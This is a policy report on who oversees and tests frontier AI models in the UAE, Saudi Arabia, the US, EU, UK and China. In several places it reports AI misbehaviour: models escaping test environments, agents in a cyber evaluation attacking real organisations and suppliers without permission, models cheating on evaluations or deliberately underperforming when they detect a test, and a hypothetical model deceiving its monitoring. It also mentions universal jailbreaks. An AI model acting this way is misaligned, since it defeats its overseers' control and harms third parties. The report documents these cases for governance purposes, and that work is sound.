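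Other parts were unfinished. G42's top council for responsible AI had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", so it had presumably done little by then. External audits were described only as future plans. The council gets its authority from G42's chief executive. Business leaders who expect to break the company's general AI policy can apply in advance for an exception.

G42 described its testing at some length, but most of that testing was not for dangerous capabilities. One of its benchmarks rates Arabic answers for correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another tests medical models for clinical safety and bias. Both are useful, particularly for languages that American developers neglect, but neither tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The report also gives no results for either of the framework's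 thresholds. Outsiders can't tell whether G42 ran such tests privately or relied on the presumption that weaker models are safe.

The report also describes the framework as having a threshold for "autonomous decision-making risks". The published framework has no such threshold, and G42's online summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. The most likely explanation is careless drafting rather than an unpublished revision. In February 2026, a year after the framework came out, G42's *Publications* list still showed only the original version.

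### Saudi Arabia's authority and its company

A royal order created SDAIA in August 2019. Cabinet Resolution 292, from that December, makes SDAIA's National Data Management Office responsible for setting policies, standards and controls for data and AI, and for checking that others comply. Unlike AIATC, SDAIA is therefore a national authority, and its mandate is wide enough to cover frontier models.

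SDAIA's power to punish is much narrower and comes mainly from the Personal Data Protection Law, which allows fines of up to five million riyals (about $1.3 million). SDAIA can therefore penalise a company that leaks patients' records, but it has no evident power to penalise one that releases a model able to help someone make a pathogen. It also does not supervise the whole field, since a separate National Cybersecurity Authority sets security controls.

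SDAIA used to build models as well, including ALLaM, an Arabic language model. In May 2025 the crown prince launched HUMAIN, which builds data centres, sells computing power and now offers ALLaM to the public through a chatbot. This moved the commercial work out of the regulator, much as Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

Saudi Arabia separates SDAIA, the regulator, from HUMAIN, the developer, but the crown prince weakens that separation by chairing both. He also chairs the sovereign wealth fund that owns HUMAIN and is prime minister. An SDAIA official who wanted to delay a HUMAIN model would therefore be asking HUMAIN's chairman for support. One objection to the reform after Deepwater Horizon was that the same official still oversaw both safety and revenue. That objection applies with more force in Saudi Arabia, because the regulator has no independent legislature to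 support it.

Three Saudi documents from 2026 bear on how SDAIA might use its mandate:

| Document | Status | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Framework | Probably not by itself; a law, licence or contract could make it compulsory |
| Responsible AI Policy | Published as a draft | Not as a draft |
| AI-First Policy | Published as a draft | Not as a draft |

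A risk management framework normally explains how an organisation should identify, rate and reduce its risks. Even a voluntary framework can be useful, especially if ministries require their suppliers to follow it. But none of the three documents, whatever dangers they list, clearly empowers SDAIA to hold back a HUMAIN model. An "AI-first" approach usually means that agencies consider AI before other ways of doing a job, which would add to the pressure to adopt it quickly.

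HUMAIN, founded a year after the Seoul summit, also lacks a public commitment like G42's. Neither HUMAIN nor SDAIA seems to have published tests of ALLaM for biological or cyber capabilities. ALLaM is well behind the frontier, so the immediate danger is small. The lack of a commitment and published tests will matter more if HUMAIN uses its new data centres to train a much stronger model.

### American conditions on chips and data centres

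Both states depend on American chips. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send the most advanced ones to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and HUMAIN, on condition that the companies met strict security and reporting requirements.

The full conditions are not public, but earlier arrangements show what American officials care about. A 2024 scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance covers physical and network security, customer screening and chip tracking, and allows on-site inspections. Microsoft's investment in G42 that year came with security assurances that both governments supported, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

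These rules matter more as American developers move into the region, because a thief could then steal the weights of a leading American model from a server in the Gulf. OpenAI is a partner in a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, and xAI plans to use a 500-megawatt data centre with HUMAIN.

| Danger | Do the American conditions address it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody diverts chips to China | Yes, this is their main purpose |
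| Somebody steals an American model's weights from a Gulf data centre | Largely, through the security requirements |
| A hostile group rents computing power | Partly, through customer screening |
| G42 or HUMAIN trains a model with dangerous capabilities | No known duty to test for them |
| G42 or HUMAIN publishes the weights of such a model | No known restriction |

The last two gaps matter in practice because each company's approved allocation of chips is large enough, in principle, to train a model that California would regulate as a frontier model. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 35,000 of them running for 90 days at a third of that speed would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. California's law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10^26. G42 and HUMAIN might lack the researchers to make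 good use of the chips, or might prefer to rent them out, but the limit on the number of chips wouldn't prevent them from training such a model.

American models hosted in the Gulf come with their developers' safeguards, and in some cases US officials have tested them before release. A hospital in Riyadh that uses one may get better-tested AI than a local model, but the hospital also depends on decisions made in Washington. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, it showed that it could cut off foreign users of a leading model at will. Gulf governments can reasonably conclude that they need their own models, or open ones that nobody can switch off. If they act on that conclusion, American conditions will have encouraged the development of AI that those conditions don't cover.

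In November 2026 the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration with the US, the UK, Qatar and six other countries. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's aim as preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Saudi Arabia was not among the signatories listed. "Misuse" could include terrorists using a model, but the focus on transfers suggests that the main worry is still who obtains the technology.

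The Commerce Department is more independent of G42 and HUMAIN than AIATC or SDAIA is, and it can refuse the next shipment of chips. But it has its own conflict of interest, because since July 2025 it has also run a programme to promote exports of American AI, and a strict inspection in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could jeopardise a sale. Its leverage also weakens over time, because recovering delivered chips is much harder than withholding new ones.

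## How do the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom divide the oversight of frontier models?

A company does not need permission to release a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The three differ in who must be told about the model and who could force its withdrawal after release. The European Commission can order a model withdrawn from the EU market. US federal officials have halted one company's models, using export-control powers that Congress never clearly extended to AI. California and New York collect reports and can fine developers, but neither can block a release. The UK tests models but has no law on frontier AI.

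### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

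The NSA runs the benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Besides government access for up to 30 days before release, the order encourages early access for "trusted partners", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A power company, for example, could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its own software before attackers can use the model too.

The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also had the security agencies deal directly with the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. The signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary instead, which puts a cabinet member between them and the government's civilian testers.

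The benchmark is limited to cyber capabilities, so being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would not make a model "covered".

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In a letter dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

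There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, because secrecy prevents developers from tuning their models to it and hides from foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, because a company could know who decides, how long they have and how to appeal without learning any test questions.

### How the Commerce Department stopped a release

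The June order states that it imposes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but ten days later the administration forced two models off the market.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence for something that didn't require one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

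A tip from another American company seems to have prompted the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the US government and Britain's AISI in the weeks before launch. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had been shown found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Commerce did not make its evidence public at the time.

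On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days.

The legal basis for these controls is doubtful. Commerce had never treated an AI model as controlled technology, and it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Because Commerce withdrew the controls, a court might well dismiss the case without deciding whether they were lawful.

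Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global (2026)). Although the US divides oversight among many bodies, one department took the most drastic American action against a frontier model on its own, and no other body could veto it.

Critics argue that the episode made the voluntary process compulsory. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence. OpenAI had planned an open launch on 26 June but, at the government's request, released the model only to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but its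 main competitor had just lost two products.

This is persuasive for the summer of 2026 but weaker as a description of a lasting system, since OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and had its clearance within 12 days. A licence would also give a company published criteria and a decision it could challenge, neither of which it has now. Both Anthropic and the Center for American Progress accept that the government may need to block a dangerous model, and they want Congress to create that power with clear limits.

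### The September Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now takes part through SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The two-page text calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The text is much wider in scope than the June order. It also covers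 models that break into systems by themselves. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside a test environment.

The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| By | What each company promised |
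|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for those safeguards and, if possible, have a committee of independent directors review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors are meant to check. This may be useful if the auditors help to write the standards. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

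Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). When Trump listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. The omission is notable because a company that publicly promises an audit and never carries it out may well be deceiving its customers. State law offers another way to enforce such a promise.

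### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the only American statutes written specifically for catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's was enacted first. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher, and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with California's approach.

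| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Company threshold | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
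| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with a shorter deadline for imminent danger |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report that accompanies a new model must summarise the developer's assessment of these risks and any role outside evaluators played. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries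 cover part of the period before release that China's filing rules leave out.

Neither state sets a safety standard of its own. Each company writes its own framework and must follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one, which might tempt developers to promise less. These rules could also give the Accord some legal force. If OpenAI wrote its external auditor into its California framework and then failed to use one, it could be breaking state law.

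The threshold of 10^26 operations is another weakness. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, and neither law would cover a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override both laws but has not yet agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect on those laws depends on winning the lawsuits.

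The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law covers matters such as biased hiring decisions and has little to do with frontier safety. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft that would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state laws. By the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report, and Trump opposed new federal legislation. This makes it harder to override state laws, because members who want binding safety rules have little reason to give up California's without federal rules in return. SB 53 remains in force, and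 the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

### The EU's rules for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model nonetheless poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, so it could cover an efficient model that California's threshold excludes.

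Developers of these models have had four main duties since August 2025:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific steps. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical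 infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's original list of signatories. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. No comparable law backs G42's framework or the Seoul commitments.

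The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal, and there was no public case from which to judge how strict it will be. However, four months is a short time for an investigation, and the AI Office may have obtained changes in private.

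National authorities enforce the Act for most AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, while the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models. For frontier safety, the EU therefore has something close to a single regulator, with a clearer mandate on paper than the CAC's. The Commission does have a mild conflict between promoting AI and regulating it, because it is funding large AI computing centres and wants Europe to build competitive models. Unlike in Abu Dhabi, however, the courts can review the regulator's decisions, and it owns no stake in the companies that currently lead the field.

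### The UK has an evaluator and no frontier law

Britain's AISI tests models before and after release, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. Developers cooperate because they value its expertise, or perhaps because a refusal would look bad. Existing regulators can act within their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for instance, enforces data protection law, and Ofcom enforces online safety rules that cover some chatbots. None of them has the job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

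The Labour government promised in 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by late 2026. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

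There is a reasonable case for this order, because nearly all the developers are foreign and a strict British law might lead them to launch later in Britain. But the G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so there will be many governments to satisfy, with very different aims. A modest bill would not need to wait for them, because most of the leading developers have already accepted the EU's Code, and a duty to give AISI access before release would add little to what several of them do voluntarily.

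Britain has hosted another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed them in December. The talks began after King Charles invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland, and a non-profit foundation drafted the text. The principles call for a "human-centred approach" to AI but give AISI no new powers.

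### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $5 billion trains a model at a steady pace for 90 days from 1 January 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to sell access in all three jurisdictions from 1 June and to keep the weights private.

The model passes the EU threshold after three days and the American states' threshold after 30. The company must notify the Commission by 17 January, and probably earlier, since it knew how large the training run would be. It will already have published a framework for California and must do the same for New York. Once engineers start using the model internally, the company includes the risks in its regular summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services. It doesn't have to tell any federal agency or anyone in Britain that the model exists.

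In the spring, the company invites CAISI and AISI to test the model. If it also joins the process under the June order, it offers the government access from 2 May, 30 days before launch. By 1 June it publishes its reports for the two states and, if it has signed the Code, sends the AI Office a fuller report, then launches the model without waiting for an answer.

| Body | Must the company tell it? | Can it test the model? | Can it stop the release? |
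|---|---|---|---|
| US security agencies and CAISI | No | Only if the company agrees | No |
| US Commerce Department | No | Through CAISI | Possibly, through export controls |
| California | Yes | No | No, but it can seek fines |
| New York | Yes | No | No, but it can seek fines |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, even if the company objects | Not in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw the model |
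| UK AISI | No | Only if the company agrees | No |

If the NSA finds in May that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and asks for a delay, the company can legally refuse, but after what happened to Anthropic it probably won't. It might release the model to trusted partners first, as OpenAI did. European and British customers would then wait as well, although no European or British official had taken part in the decision.

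If the AI Office were the only regulator worried about the model, the Commission could have it withdrawn from the EU, but the company could go on selling it in the US and Britain. The company would have a strong reason to comply, since the EU fine could reach 3% of its revenue, or $150 million. California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.02% of revenue.

In July the model escapes from a test environment inside the company and breaks into a hospital supplier's network, but nobody is hurt. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The company might not have to report the incident to California, where a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. It would have to report, however, if the model had deceived it to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic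 risk. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 suggest that this gap matters. In Britain the company would have no specific duty to report as an AI developer, although the supplier might have its own duties.

A Chinese company that published the weights of an equally large model would face different checks. The AI Act would apply if the company offered the model in the EU, because open models above the systemic-risk threshold are not exempt from the main duties. The Commission could order the company to stop distributing the model but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Until the weights were public, American and British testers could examine the model only if the company agreed. US export controls don't cover a model that a Chinese company built and released in China.

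### Where the vetoes are, and where power is moving

The EU is the only one of the three where several bodies can lawfully block a model, and they can do so on different grounds. Besides the Commission, national data protection authorities can stop a service that mishandles personal data. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in January 2025. These authorities do not test for dangerous capabilities, so a model that satisfies all of them could still help someone make a weapon, and an otherwise harmless model could fail because of its privacy notice.

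Few bodies anywhere can effectively veto a model that a company uses only internally. California receives summaries, and the EU's Code covers risks during development, but neither gives officials a clear way to order a company to stop training. An internal committee may be the only body able to stop a project in time. The Accord would have independent directors oversee the controls but would leave the decision to the company.

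Power is becoming more centralised in all three jurisdictions. In Washington, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines, so an intelligence chief now leads much of the government's contact with developers on safety. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use secret, informal control over releases to favour one company over others. It offers no proof that this has happened with a release, but the administration had already been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Because the framework is unpublished, nobody outside the government can check how officials apply it.

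In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office also supervise many of the AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which would take work from national authorities. In Britain, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. It can settle disputes between departments, but it gives ministers no legal power over developers. If Burnham sought such a power, a government with a Commons majority would face fewer vetoes than the US government or the EU would.

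Governments are also coordinating across borders. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, commits its backers to the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Britain, and any EU country that wants to know about an American model before launch, already face this problem in practice, because the only officials who have kept a frontier model from their citizens on safety grounds work in Washington.

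## Who can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities?

Britain's AISI has the strongest public record of testing frontier models, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees. The European Commission can demand access by law, though little is known about how well its staff could use that access. China has laboratories that understand frontier models well, but none is known to have the power to demand another company's model before release.

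### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to a model before release, because nobody can recall published weights and even a closed model can do harm on its first day. The evaluator also needs a version without safeguards. The public version usually refuses to plan a cyberattack, so testing it shows how well the model refuses rather than what it can do. Determined users can often get past refusals. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way of generating "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. A full evaluation therefore tests the model with safeguards off, to measure the danger, and with them on, to see whether they work.

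Some questions require access to the inside of the model. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, argue that evaluators need checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and activation data, the numbers a model computes as it works. These may help detect a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which its answers alone might not reveal. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this behaviour makes pre-release tests less reliable.

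AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, so an evaluator with a small budget will tend to underestimate what a model can do.

The computers also have to be secure, because testing a model's hacking skill means letting it hack. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for at least a month while it restricted internet access and set up live monitoring. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

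Cyber tests need specialists who can build a realistic network and follow a model's attack step by step. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can score well without having the skill being tested. Biology tests need different experts. In October AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools is less effective.

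Testing for nuclear risks also requires secret knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to the Asia Society.

Finally, an evaluator must be free to publish its conclusions, even when it has good reason to withhold details such as a working attack or a recipe for a pathogen. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it found the model safe or was prevented from reporting a danger.

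### One test from design to result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. In an earlier range, The Last Ones, AISI had left a weak route for models to find. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

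Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building and securing the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

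OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November with the model's cyber safeguards off. The models had no login credentials, internet access or human help. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
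| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but at 95% confidence its true success rate on this network could be as low as 78%. Failures are harder to interpret. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and AISI acknowledges that more time or different prompts might have helped it.

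AISI also looked at how the models got in. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. An automatic score would have recorded the break-ins but not this behaviour. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI accidentally gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. The test is strong evidence that the models can move through a well-defended network once inside. It is much weaker evidence that they can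 break in from outside, and it doesn't show whether they could evade human defenders. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately next time.

The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in total, if the median is typical. The five months of skilled work on the network were the expensive part, and two models solved the network the first time AISI used it. AISI will need harder ranges to tell the next models apart and may have less time to build them.

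The private security firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Irregular used different targets, and the accidental head start may have made AISI's network easier to attack. Officials with only one of the two reports could easily have treated its conclusion as settled, which is the problem Landau expected duplication to help prevent.

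AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on the 17th. OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. It is unclear whether AISI's results influenced those decisions, and four days would have been very little time to fix a serious problem. AISI could not have delayed the launch. The main official response was advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

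### Access by goodwill, by agreement and by law

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has attracted good people despite paying less than private companies, and that its pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. They warn that its access to unreleased models is under threat because that access depends on developers' goodwill.

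That reliance could also affect what AISI publishes, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next test. There is little sign of this so far. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But outsiders might not know if AISI had softened a report.

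In the US, CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. It has worked with AISI since 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI has probably had less money than AISI. Congress allotted up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, and supporters argue that it needs far more to test systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

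CAISI is also more exposed to politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. An agency that rejects people for having worked at a leading developer will struggle to hire experts, because many of the people who know how to test these models work at those developers. But a former employee might be too lenient towards an old employer or too hard on its rivals. Rules on shareholdings and on who may handle which company's models would deal with most of that risk without excluding anyone.

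The European Commission's AI Office has the best legal access of the three, because the Commission can evaluate a model even if the company objects. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on policy, research funding or other parts of the AI Act. That year the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. Hiring contractors is a sensible start, but the office would still need its own specialists to judge whether the contractors' tests were any good.

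### Why China has a network instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not test models. It was launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, and its Chinese name literally means "network". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that this network structure spared the government from choosing a winner among competing institutions.

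CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government backs it, but in late 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. It has no known power to demand a model, set a danger threshold or delay a release. Canada and France also built their institutes as networks, so this structure is not unique to centralised states. Unusually, China did not connect its experts on severe risks to the clearance process it already requires for public chatbots.

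Several of the members test models themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable. It trains its own InternLM models, and its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Both covered risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, including weapons misuse and strategic deception. The laboratory used Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which shows that even rival states can share methods at little cost.

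The laboratory's skill and its conflict of interest both come partly from building models. Graylin and colleagues point out that it is a developer, a government-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors. Alibaba, for instance, would have good reason not to give it an unreleased model. There is little public evidence that the laboratory could require developers to hand over such models, or that its findings affect whether a model gets a filing number.

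The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

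CAICT updates its results more regularly than other Chinese evaluators, partly because an industry alliance helps bring companies in (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). However, it has usually published them without naming the models. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, but a hospital choosing between two models can't find out which one failed.

A new standards group could bring these testers closer to the regulator. On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up WG9, a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Few other Chinese bodies include so many technical and security experts.

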